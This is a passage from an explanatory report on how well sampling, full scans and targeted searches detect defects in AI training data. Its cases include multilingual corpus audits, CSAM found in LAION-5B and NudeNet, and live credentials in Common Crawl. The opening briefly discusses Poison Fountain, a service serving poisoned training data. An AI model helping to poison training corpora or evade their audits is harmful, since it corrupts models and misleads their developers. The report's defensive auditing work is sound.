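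The 68% figure describes the output of one service and doesn't show how much of that output is on the web or in any training corpus. Poison Fountain exists to serve poisoned data, yet the readers found nothing wrong with almost a third of the documents. The generator may often fail to insert an error, or some errors may have been too subtle for any of the three readers. If all three missed an error, they would have agreed perfectly that the document was clean. A high kappa therefore shows that reviewers apply a definition in the same way, but not that they catch every error.

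### A thousandth of CommonPool

The audits so far involved between 20 and about 1,000 items per corpus or language. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) studied a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. That sample contained 12.8 million items, far more than a team could look at one by one, so software searched it and people checked what the software flagged.

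To find résumés, Hong and colleagues first had a program read any text inside the images, then searched that text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". The process narrowed the sample in steps:

- The search matched 3,770 items, of which 3,634 images were still available to download.
- The researchers looked at these and kept 805 that showed a legible résumé or cover letter and weren't obviously fake.
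- For 168 of those, they found a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched the document on at least three details.

Since the sample was a thousandth of the collection, 168 confirmed résumés imply about 168,000 in the full collection. Hong and colleagues give a 95% range of 136,000 to 200,000, which they widened slightly because they were making several estimates at once.

They used a similar method to test CommonPool's privacy protection, which automatically finds faces and blurs them when somebody downloads the images. They ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random items. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. People looked at all 1,445 and confirmed a real human face in 854, while the others were drawings or false alarms. Extrapolating to the full collection gives 100 to 119 million images with faces that the software fails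 to blur, although most of those faces are very small.

Without the human check, the résumé count would have been more than 20 times too high and the face count about 70% too high. But people checked only flagged items, so both estimates are lower bounds. The résumé search would miss documents in most other languages, badly scanned ones, and any that didn't contain the search terms. More than a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked, so the researchers couldn't inspect those images.

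Confirmed résumés make up about one item in 76,000. Someone viewing images at random would need to look at about 230,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. This audit could measure something so rare because automatic flagging left fewer than 4,000 images to check. Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates, and they point out that such items can matter legally however few there are.

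### What the samples could have missed

The table applies the rule of three, in its exact form, to four of the audits, assuming that the samples were random and the reviewers recognised every bad item.

| Audit | Items read | Highest defect rate compatible with finding none | Chance of missing a defect that affects 1% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudugunta and colleagues | 20 per language | 14% | 82% |
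| Kreutzer and colleagues | 100 per corpus | 3.0% | 37% |
| Oepen and colleagues | 348 per language (average) | 0.9% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues (POSEIDON) | 600 in total | 0.5% | 0.2% |

These limits can be large in absolute terms. The English part of mC4 has about 3 billion sentences, so even if a defect does not appear in a sample of 100 lines, 90 million sentences could still have it. In MADLAD-400, if one in ten of a language's pages had been pornographic, a sample of 20 documents would still have had a 12% chance of containing none.

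Pooling the samples from all languages helps if a defect is about equally common everywhere. The roughly 10,000 documents that the MADLAD-400 reviewers read would very probably include at least one example of a defect that affected 0.1% of the documents in every language. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which covers an earlier version of HPLT, reports a check of 50 documents from each group of crawls in each language. Fifty were too few to compare the groups within any one language, but the pooled samples showed that a document from the newer Common Crawl snapshots was about half as likely to be unnatural as one from the older crawls. Pooling doesn't help find a defect that is confined to one language, because only that language's 20 or 50 documents could include it.

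The reviewers also mostly found the kinds of defect they were looking for. Kreutzer and colleagues asked their volunteers about language, translation, and offensive or pornographic content, but not about personal information. A volunteer could have correctly marked a line of fluent Shona as good even if it contained a stranger's home address.

These audits still reveal a lot for the effort they take. When half of a language's documents are in the wrong language, or a tenth are pornographic, anyone who reads 100 at random will almost certainly notice, often without knowing the language well. Many of the corpora had been public for some time before anyone did this. A clean sample does not provide comparably strong evidence that a rare defect is absent.

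Audits based on hand-read samples do not show how many defects the readers overlooked, because that would require a complete and correct count for the same corpus. Nobody has read all 8.7 million Lombard pairs in NLLB, and no program can yet be trusted to judge them. A full count is possible for defects that a program can recognise. Šuppa and colleagues, for example, could test rules about websites and other metadata against every Slovak document in FineWeb2.

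## Comparisons of samples with full scans and targeted searches

A few studies have compared a sample with a more complete count of the same corpus. Programs counted properties such as a page's file type, while a team took about two years to judge 400,000 scanned pages by eye.

### A hundred samples of one crawl

Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 segments of about equal size, and some researchers save storage by analysing a single segment as a 1% sample. Thompson (2024) tested how well this works in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*. For four crawls from 2019 to 2023, Thompson ranked the 100 most common file types in the whole crawl and compared that ranking with the ranking of the same types in each segment. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.93 and ranged from 0.85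 to 0.97.

A less common file type could be missing from a segment, though. The 2019 crawl contained 37,414 Microsoft Office files that websites had served as generic data, about one file in 79,000. A random 1% of the crawl would contain about 374 of them, and almost certainly between 310 and 440, but three neighbouring segments contained 354, none and 2. Chance can't explain differences that large. The files probably came in batches from a few websites, and only some segments received a batch. Each segment is in effect a cluster sample, so even 30 million pages can lack a file type that a random sample of 300,000 would probably include.

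Such gaps were rare in Thompson's data, where 16 of 40,000 counts were zero. But Thompson included only the 100 most common types to limit the number of gaps, so the test provides little evidence about rarer types.

### Common categories and rare phrases in Chinese web text

Zhang and colleagues, who built the streaming sampler for Chinese web text, measured the loss of rare items more directly. Their method has four steps:

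1. They take a streaming sample from the start of the corpus.
2. They extract frequent phrases with byte-pair encoding, a method that developers also use to split text into tokens for language models. It starts with single characters, joins the two neighbours that occur together most often into one token, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The Chinese for "watch online" has four characters, two for each word. If the words are common in the sample, the program joins each of them, and if the phrase is common too, it later becomes a single token.
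3. A language model sorts the tokens into normal content, adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and anomalous text, with the help of web search results for each token. On tokens that experts had labelled, it was right 97.3% of the time.
4. They add up how often the tokens in each category occur. Only tokens of at least three Chinese characters count, so a result of 20% adult content means a fifth of these longer phrases, not a fifth of the documents.

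They then ran the same steps on the full corpus. A 0.25% sample reproduced the category shares with a relative error of 4.25%, so a share of 20% would typically be off by less than one percentage point. Extracting and counting the tokens was 148.4 times faster on the sample and used about 1/36 of the memory, but the sample contained only 76.83% of the distinct tokens.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a corpus contains a billion long phrases, and 5% of them are about gambling. A random 0.25% sample contains about 125,000 gambling phrases, and chance moves that number by less than 1%. A betting site's name that occurs 400 times in the corpus will occur once in the sample on average, with a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Even if it occurs once, byte-pair encoding won't make it a token, because more frequent phrases use up the available merges. Losing the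 name hardly affects the gambling total, since 400 occurrences are a tiny part of 50 million.

The correlations fit this explanation. For the tokens that the sample recovered, the ordinary correlation between their shares of the sampled text and their shares of the full corpus was 99.93%, a figure dominated by a few very frequent tokens. The rank correlation, which weights every token's position equally, was 86.88%. The sample therefore preserved the frequencies of the most common tokens almost perfectly but changed the rank order of many rarer ones.

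The 4.25% error is a weighted average over categories. If the weights follow the categories' sizes, as seems likely, a large error in a small category would barely change it. In the February 2026 crawl, for example, gaming made up 0.07% of the longer phrases, and an estimate of twice that share would add little to the average. The error also seems to vary between tests. When Zhang and colleagues compared streaming with random selection, using 30% of a Chinese crawl as the reference, samples of only 0.10% had errors of about 2.6%. A smaller sample shouldn't do better on average, so some of the difference probably comes from the choice of reference or from chance in a single draw.

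Missing tokens matter more for some questions than for others. Zhang and colleagues used samples to estimate that adult content, gambling and other pollution made up 83.38% of the longer phrases in the Chinese part of OSCAR and 0.50% in WuDao, a more carefully curated corpus. Sampling error could not plausibly reverse that ranking. They also report that 96.4% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of 11 corpora, a figure much more sensitive to missed tokens. If a token is in two corpora and each sample has a 77% chance of recovering it, then 37% of the time that it is found at all, it will be found in only one. The true share of tokens unique to one corpus is therefore probably lower.

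Comparing a sample with the full corpus also can't reveal mistakes that affect both. If the language model classifies an innocent phrase as gambling, it does so in both the sample and the full count. The full count is also incomplete, because byte-pair encoding stops after a fixed number of joins. A stolen password that appears ten times in a huge corpus would have no token in either list, so the 76.83% doesn't describe the chance of finding one.

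### Three hundred Slovak documents

In their audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, Šuppa and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which documents to read. They showed the language model Claude Sonnet 5 a sample of 300, which they had selected in one of four ways:

- at random
- by the lowest confidence scores from the classifier that had labelled the documents as Slovak
- by disagreement between that label and three other language classifiers
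- by the largest clusters of near-duplicates.

The model received the first 400 characters of each document and its metadata, such as its web address. It then proposed rules for finding faulty documents across the whole corpus. A rule could be as simple as "every page on this hosting service". Šuppa and colleagues also ran the model three times as an agent, which could count and search across the whole corpus and choose up to 300 documents to read.

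A native Slovak speaker judged a selection of the documents that the rules matched, without knowing which rule had matched each one. The speaker labelled a document defective if it was junk or wasn't in Slovak. In the table, a rule counts as validated if the speaker labelled at least five of its documents and found at least half of them defective. "Wrong language" covers documents in Czech, English or a mixture of languages.

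| Selection | Documents read | Rules proposed | Rules validated | Kinds of defect validated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 7 | 2 | Content farm, wrong language | $1.22 |
| Low confidence | 300 | 6 | 4 | Content farm, wrong language, adult tag farm | $1.03 |
| Classifiers disagree | 300 | 5 | 2 | Content farm, wrong language | $1.16 |
| Near-duplicates | 300 | 5 | 2 | Wrong language, injected advertising | $1.06 |
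| Agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | 2 | Content farm, adult keyword spam | $2.21 |
| Agent, run 2 | 180 | 4 | 3 | Content farm, wrong language, adult keyword spam | $2.84 |
| Agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | 3 | Content farm, wrong language, adult keyword spam | $2.45 |

The low-confidence sample led to more validated rules than any agent run, for less than half the price. But only the agent runs produced validated rules for the adult keyword spam, and only the fixed samples led to the tag farm and the advertising widget pasted into pages on unrelated websites. Together the four samples cost $4.46 and covered four kinds of defect, while the three agent runs cost $7.50 and covered three.

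The detection formula predicts much of what the random sample found and missed:

| Defect | Documents matched | Share of corpus | Average number in 300 random documents | Chance that the 300 contain none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 1,408,437 | 5.32% | 16 | 1 in 13 million |
| Adult keyword spam, broadest rule | 102,474 | 0.39% | 1.2 | 31% |
| Adult keyword spam, narrowest rule | about 52,000 | 0.20% | 0.6 | 55% |
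| Adult tag farm | 1,717 | 0.0065% | 0.02 | 98% |

Any random sample of 300 documents would contain pages from the content farm, and 16 pages from the same two hosting domains are hard to overlook. The adult spam is easier to miss. A random sample of that size has a 69% chance of containing at least one page that matches the broadest rule, but a reader who sees one pornographic page has no reason to suspect a network of them. The chance of seeing three or more is only 11%. To have a 95% chance of including even one page from the tag farm, a random sample would need about 46,000 documents, which would take a person roughly 1,400 hours to read.

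The content farm is a good argument for including some random documents in any audit. FineWeb2's filters had let it through, and its pages didn't look suspicious by the usual signals. Their average language confidence was 0.98, none was in a large duplicate cluster, and all three additional classifiers labeled 87% of them as Slovak. Raising the filters' thresholds wouldn't have helped much, since 86.6% of the farm's pages would still have passed, compared with 52% of the other documents.

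Whether a sample reveals the farm depends on which crawls the documents come from. The farm hardly existed before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. A random sample of 300 Slovak documents from that crawl would contain about 116 pages from the farm, while a sample from the 2020 crawls would probably contain none.

A check of the full corpus also found that 13 document identifiers occurred twice. The chance that a random sample of 300 documents would include both documents from any of these pairs is about one in 600 million.

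#### The cost of checking every document

Having the same model judge every document would cost far more than reading a sample, and the cost would recur with each new crawl. Šuppa and colleagues measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents when they sent the model 400-character extracts in batches of twenty. For all 26.5 million documents, that comes to $90,456, or $12,309 counting only the basic price of the tokens.

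Their seven finished rules and two metadata checks run over the entire corpus in 0.7 seconds. They are this fast because they use information that others had already computed for every document, such as language scores and swear word counts. A rule that had to search the text itself would take longer. The rules also find only what somebody has already described, whereas running a model on every document could in principle detect something new.

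#### How much the comparison can support

The agent differed from the fixed samples in more than choosing its own documents. It could also read them at length and had tools for counting and searching, so the comparison can't show how much it gained or lost by choosing what to read. Each fixed sample also had only one run, so luck could account for a difference of one rule.

The low-confidence sample's lead is especially thin. One native speaker labelled 255 documents. What counted as junk was clarified partway through, and a model then proposed the verdicts, which the speaker adopted without deliberating over each one. Šuppa and colleagues later found seven labels they had lost in tabulation. Restoring these labels moved the low-confidence sample from a tie with the best agent runs to a lead of one rule.

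The exact counts are also uncertain as measures of how many documents are defective. The rule for the content farm matches 1,408,437 documents, but the speaker judged only 14 of 19 to be defective. The 95% interval for that share is 51% to 88%, or about 720,000 to 1.24 million defective documents.

Nobody measured the recall of the agents' seven rules, which match 6.1% of the corpus. The speaker found two defective documents in a random sample of 25, which is consistent with a defect rate between 2% and 25%. The rules could therefore catch most of the defective documents or less than a quarter of them.

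A fourth agent run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, gives some reason to suspect gaps. It reported 903,273 apparently machine-translated pages on Slovak versions of foreign websites, which the three earlier runs had not reported. The native speaker hasn't checked these pages. If they are defective, a random sample of 300 would contain about ten of them, so the difficulty would be recognising them rather than drawing a big enough sample.

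### Two years with 400,000 scanned pages

RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. Researchers use it to train and test programs that recognise types of document. It is one of the few large datasets whose label errors people have both estimated from a sample and counted in full.

In *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) sampled 1,000 pages from each category and judged 8.1% of the labels to be wrong. Another 1.7% of the pages fitted more than one category.

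The creators of RVL-CDIP never defined its labels, so Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote criteria for each category before counting errors in the full dataset. Seven volunteer undergraduates then looked at all 400,000 pages over about two years. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the count probably misses some errors.

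The review found problems with 10.5% of the labels. In 5.2% of cases the page fitted none of the 16 categories, in 3.8% another category was correct, and in 1.5% more than one category fitted. Leaving out that last group gives a figure comparable with the earlier 8.1%:

| Category | Wrong labels, sampled estimate | Wrong labels, full review |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 16.9% | 30.8% |
| Invoice | 11.0% | 14.4% |
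| Handwritten | 7.7% | 11.6% |
| Form | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Résumé | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| All 16 categories | 8.1% | 9.0% |

The overall gap of 0.9 points is small but about twice the sampling error of the earlier estimate. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some errors can be seen only across many pages. For example, the students had to read a great deal before they noticed that press releases appeared under both news articles and presentations, and more often under presentations.

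A simpler explanation is that the reviewers' standard changed. Almost the whole gap comes from letters. In the other 15 categories together, the sample gave 7.5% and the full review 7.6%. Among letters, the share that fitted no category rose from 3.4% to 15.3%. If 15.3% of letters had fitted no category by the earlier reviewers' standard, their sample of 1,000 letters should have contained about 153 such pages, give or take 22, but they reported 34. Chance can't produce a shortfall that large, so the two reviews must have applied different standards. Larson and Leach revised their criteria during the review, and they acknowledge that their growing familiarity with the pages may have played a part.

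The comparison is therefore weak evidence that sampling itself understates errors, and better evidence that the definition of an error can matter more than the number of pages people read. The total also depends on how one counts. *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) put the label error at 12% a few months before the 10.5% figure. Counting the pages that remained "unsure" would raise the later figure to 11.5%.

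The 2023 paper describes the earlier sample as coming from the pages reserved for testing models, while Larson and Leach describe it as coming from the training pages. This discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, because the full review found similar error rates in both sets of pages.

#### When a full scan does worse than a sample

Larson and Leach also tried a common automated method on the 40,000 test pages. It trains a model on the existing labels and flags pages where the model's confident prediction differs from the label. Depending on the model, the method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.8% in the human review, including the unsure cases. The flagged pages contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

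The earlier sample of 16,000 pages came much closer, at 9.8% with the ambiguous pages included, although the automated method had checked every test page. Like the first-pass model in the lidar project, these models had been trained on the same mistakes they were supposed to detect. For example, 494 pages contain the phrase "image not available", and 375 of those are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified a page that reads "image not available online" as an advertisement.

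People easily spotted the placeholder page in a sample, partly because of the sampling design. On average, a random sample of 1,000 pages from the whole collection would contain one such page, while a random sample of 1,000 advertisements would contain about 15.

#### Duplicates and private data

The two studies also estimated how many test pages have a copy in the training data, or a page that uses the same template. Such overlap makes a model look better than it is, because it was trained on pages very similar to the test pages. In the earlier study, software found the most similar training page for each test page, and people judged 1,086 of the closest pairs. Larson and colleagues extrapolated from these judgments that at least 32% of test pages had a match.

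The full search compared every test page with every training page, 12.8 billion pairs in all, and kept the ten closest candidates for each test page. It then checked the candidates' images and text in more detail. This put the compromised share of the test at 35.2%. Both this figure and the sample's are minimums, and the full search caught only 82.9% of the true matches in a hand-checked set of pairs. The sample was enough to show that about a third of the test was compromised, but it couldn't produce a list of the pages to remove, which anyone repairing the dataset needs.

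The results for private data are similar. In the earlier sample of 1,000 résumés, 7.7% contained a US Social Security number. At that rate, about 1,900 of the collection's 25,000 résumés would contain one, with a range of roughly 1,500 to 2,400. The full inspection found 2,342 Social Security numbers across all categories, which is consistent with the estimate if most of them are on résumés.

A random sample can miss rarer details entirely. The inspection recorded 43 mentions of somebody's religion. If these were on 43 separate pages, a random sample of 16,000 pages from the whole collection would have a 17% chance of containing none of them.

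### Which losses have been measured

The studies of crawl segments and Chinese phrases come closest to measuring only what sampling loses, because the same program counted the sample and the larger collection. Their results cover only file types and phrases that are fairly frequent in a whole crawl or corpus. Thompson's study is the only one of these comparisons that used many samples of the same data, so it could show how much samples differ from each other.

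The evidence is much weaker for defects that need human judgement. In RVL-CDIP, the reviewers' standard changed along with the number of pages, and in the Slovak corpus, nobody knows the full set of defective documents. The losses for the adult spam and the tag farm were calculated from the size of each group, not observed over repeated samples.

None of these studies measured how often reviewers overlook defects in the random samples they read. RVL-CDIP would now be a good dataset for measuring this, since Larson and Leach have released their annotations for every page. New reviewers could read random samples under the final criteria, and their answers could be compared with the full review page by page. That would separate label errors that were not in the sample from those the reviewers missed. The same comparison isn't possible for leaked medical records or illegal images in a web corpus,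 because no complete count of them exists.

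## Cases in which a full or targeted search found what inspection had not

Several organisations have searched training datasets for illegal images that child-protection agencies already knew about. The best-documented search covered LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion captioned links to images on the web. In December 2023, David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The search found 3,226 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), and outside experts validated 1,008 of them.

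The nonprofit LAION assembled the dataset from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was withdrawing its datasets for a safety review.

### What LAION had checked before release

In 2021 LAION released its first dataset, LAION-400M, which contained 413 million image-text pairs and later became part of LAION-5B. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes its filters step by step. They relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A program used CLIP to compare each image with words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn", and marked the image if one of the two best matches was a sexual term. It then deleted a marked image if its caption contained words related to children or if CLIP matched the image to such words.

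The team also looked at some of the deleted images, found that many were harmless, and concluded that the filter was cautious. This was evidence of low precision but gave no information about recall.

The team also annotated 3,456 items by hand to test its label for adult content. Twelve were adult images. The label had correctly flagged four of these and wrongly flagged 73 other items. Schuhmann judged the overall rate of adult content, under 1%, low enough to be "not an issue". If the sample was random, it implies that LAION-400M contains about 1.4 million adult images and that the label flagged only a third of them. With only twelve examples, however, the 95% interval for that share runs from 10% to 65%.

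*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a new adult-content classifier built for the dataset. An early version caught 96% of the adult images in a test set that people had checked, but a test on adult content in general can't show how much CSAM a filter would miss. The paper's appendix also cites "manual inspection of the results" as validation of the collection process. It adds that anyone could use LAION's search tool to see that the safety labels removed almost all unsafe results, which gave "confidence" about training on the data. But the results of a few searches are a convenience sample, which is weak evidence about rare images.

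Schuhmann and colleagues called the LAION dataset unfinished and recommended it only for academic research. In a 2021 chat that 404 Media found, LAION's lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

### Why viewing a sample would not have worked

The detection formula shows how many images somebody would have had to view:

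- 5.85 billion links ÷ 3,226 suspected instances ≈ one in 1.8 million
- 3 × 1.8 million ≈ 5.4 million random images for a 95% chance of including at least one

Viewing a sample of that size at one second per image would take about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. If only the 1,008 validated instances are counted, the required sample grows to 17.4 million images. If suspected instances were as common in LAION-400M as in the full dataset, there was about a 0.2% chance that the 3,456 annotated items included at least one.

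A sample targeted at images likely to be unsafe would have been smaller but still very large. LAION's classifier labelled 3% of LAION-5B, about 175 million images, as unsafe. Even if those images included all 3,226 suspected instances, a viewer would have had to look at about 163,000 randomly chosen images from that group for a 95% chance of seeing one instance.

The viewer would also have had to recognise it. People often can't tell from a picture whether somebody is 17 or 19, and Thiel said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that even specialists had found some images too ambiguous to classify. A database of known images avoids part of this difficulty because investigators may already have identified the victim.

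404 Media reports that most American institutions, including Thiel's, may not legally view such material, even to verify it. A few organisations have special arrangements. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation may download and view images for its work under an agreement with prosecutors, and two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility. Repeated exposure can also cause reviewers lasting distress, and victims have an interest in as few people as possible seeing the images.

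### How the Stanford search worked

Thiel's method depended on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from files. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash changes little when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so it can also identify altered copies. Child-protection agencies keep lists of hashes of known CSAM, and a program can compare a new image with millions of entries without anyone having to look at it.

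The search combined several steps:

1. Thiel selected links that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe.
2. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service fetched each image and compared its perceptual hash with those of known CSAM.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may view such material, checked the matches.
4. For confirmed images, a program found the most similar images in LAION-5B, using numerical descriptions that CLIP had produced, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
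5. A classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn looked for CSAM that wasn't on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring images.
6. Thiel compared exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of CSAM.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the dataset. The first pass produced 27 PhotoDNA matches. A search for similar images then added 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those matched. That is one match in every 22 images still online, compared with one suspected instance in 1.8 million links for the whole dataset. As with the résumés in CommonPool, software had to reduce the number of candidates before people could usefully check them.

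PhotoDNA accepted only five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so Thiel used PhotoDNA for a targeted search rather than a full scan.

#### Had anyone looked and missed it?

Annotators reviewed a sample of LAION-400M for adult content, but there is no sign that they were looking for CSAM. The claim that a sample of that size would almost certainly have missed CSAM is an inference from arithmetic. Google's developers did find more common problems when they audited LAION-400M while building an image generator: pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

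There is more direct evidence of two other misses. Thiel told Hendrix that the project began when an outsider reported suspicious items, and that the first sample the team sent to PhotoDNA produced no matches. Before the Stanford report, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, had written that people had spent "a lot of time and energy" looking for CSAM and found none. 404 Media quotes the statement but doesn't describe how those people searched, so the article doesn't show which method failed.

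### A lower bound, and what LAION removed

According to 404 Media, Thiel's report describes its count as a "significant undercount". Hash lists are incomplete, classifiers make mistakes, and Thiel had no copy of the images as LAION had first processed them. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If illegal images had disappeared at the same rate as others, the original number would have been about 43% higher than the number still online. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the search had found. Even at five times 3,226, only about one image in 363,000 would be illegal, and a viewer would need a random sample of about 1.1 million to be likely to see one.

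In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To make it, LAION matched the dataset's stored fingerprints and web addresses against 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre, plus a list from Thiel. LAION found 2,236 links this way, including the 1,008 validated ones, and removed them without opening any.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. That bound is reasonable for what the partners' lists could match, but it doesn't justify LAION's claim to have refuted estimates of many thousands of links in the dataset, because exact fingerprints miss altered copies and no list includes images that the agencies haven't seen. LAION's figures suggest such gaps. Thiel supplied 3,114 fingerprints, but only 1,714 links matched them, and the totals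 imply that the other two lists caught 522 links that Thiel's had not.

LAION also filtered more broadly. For one version of Re-LAION-5B, it removed about 65 million links, or 29,000 for every known match, because its classifier had scored the items above 0.95 for being unsafe and their captions contained suspicious keywords. For the other version, it used a threshold of 0.45 and removed 176 million. These cuts probably removed some CSAM that was not on any list, but nobody has measured how much.

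Removing so many links also helped conceal which ones were illegal. Thiel had worried that if only the illegal links were deleted, anyone could find them by comparing the old dataset with the new one. With Re-LAION-5B, that comparison also returns millions of other links.

### A dataset for training nudity detectors

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites that researchers use to build software that detects nudity. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports that it searched NudeNet with image-matching software and manual review. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or other harmful material involving minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. The centre didn't search for CSAM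 that was new to it, so the dataset may contain more.

The prevalence is about one in 1,000, far higher than in LAION-5B. A random sample of 3,100 images would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 680, and a sample of 1,000 a 62% chance. Nevertheless, the collection was available for download from June 2019 until the centre asked the hosting website to remove it. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of these and found that 13 had used the images themselves.

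The centre doesn't mention any earlier sampled review, so NudeNet isn't a documented case of a sample missing something. Sample size also seems a poor explanation for the delay. Researchers may never have looked at the images, or may have assumed that the people in them were adults. Some may have noticed a problem and kept quiet for legal reasons. Nearly 70 of the images focused on children who were, or appeared to be, pre-pubescent. These would probably have been easier to recognise, but they made up only one in 10,000 images, so a viewer would have needed a random sample of about 30,000 to be reasonably sure of seeing one.

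### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon scans data from the public web for known CSAM before it trains models on it. Amazon (2026) gives the results for 2025 in a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Its software flagged 1,098,047 items, and the company removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers then confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

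Whoever runs a perceptual scan has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. In January, before Amazon released the final counts, a spokesperson said the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026).

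Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that about 380,000 of the reports, from the first half of 2025, had a box marked "Generative AI" ticked. Journalists and legislators took this as evidence of a large amount of AI-generated CSAM, but Amazon said that none of the material it had reported was AI-generated. NCMEC also complained that the reports contained too little information to act on.

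A small sample would have revealed the false alarms. If people had checked 100 random flagged items before Amazon reported any, they would have had a 67% chance of finding no CSAM. With that result, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the flagged items were CSAM. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people at Amazon now confirm each detection before the company reports it.

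Amazon's transparency report for 2025 gives the number of items scanned only as "billions", so the prevalence is hard to calculate. If Amazon scanned two billion items, confirmed CSAM made up one in 457,000, and a random sample would have needed 1.4 million items for a 95% chance of including one. If it scanned ten billion, the sample would have needed 6.8 million. Amazon doesn't mention a sampled review before the scan, so the conclusion that sampling would have missed the material is again inferred from arithmetic.

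### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Web pages sometimes contain passwords and API keys, codes that let a program use an online service. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes the security company Truffle Security's full scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. The company used twenty servers to search 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages for strings that resembled credentials. Its program then tested whether each one still worked by trying to authenticate with the corresponding service.

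The scan found 11,908 different working credentials on 2.76 million pages. One key, for a service that rates neighbourhoods for walkability, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Leon's headline refers to the Chinese developer DeepSeek because DeepSeek trained on Common Crawl. But Truffle Security scanned the public archive, not DeepSeek's final training data, and filters may have removed some of the pages from that data.

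About one page in 970 contained a working credential, so a random sample of 2,900 pages would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such page. But someone reading the sample would probably have missed the credential. Many of the credentials were in the code behind the page, such as the code for a sign-up form. Text extraction removes most of this code, so the credentials might not appear in the finished documents. Even someone reading the raw code couldn't tell by looking whether a credential still worked.

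A sample that included one key would also reveal little about the others. About 4,400 of the credentials (37%) appeared on only one page each, and a random sample of 2,900 pages would have about a one in 200 chance of including even one of them.

Leon doesn't mention a sampled review of the archive, so this is another case where we can only suppose that a sample would have missed the credentials. The scan also had a gap, because it counted only credentials that still worked when Truffle Security tested them. Leon reports that the archive contained far more strings that looked like credentials but failed the test. Some of these were probably examples or expired keys. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to warn the owners of working accounts, but a model can learn to write passwords into code from credentials that don't work as well as from those that do.

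### What the sample sizes have in common

| Case | Number found | Prevalence | Random sample for a 95% chance of one | Earlier sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, suspected | 3,226 images | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million | Part of the data, for adult content |
| LAION-5B, validated | 1,008 images | 1 in 5.8 million | 17.4 million | Part of the data, for adult content |
| NudeNet, known or suspected | about 680 images | 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 | None mentioned |
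| NudeNet, identified or known victims | about 120 images | 1 in 5,800 | 17,500 | None mentioned |
| Amazon, if it scanned 2 billion items | 4,376 items | 1 in 457,000 | 1.4 million | None mentioned |
| Common Crawl, working credentials | 2.76 million pages | 1 in 970 | 2,900 | None mentioned |

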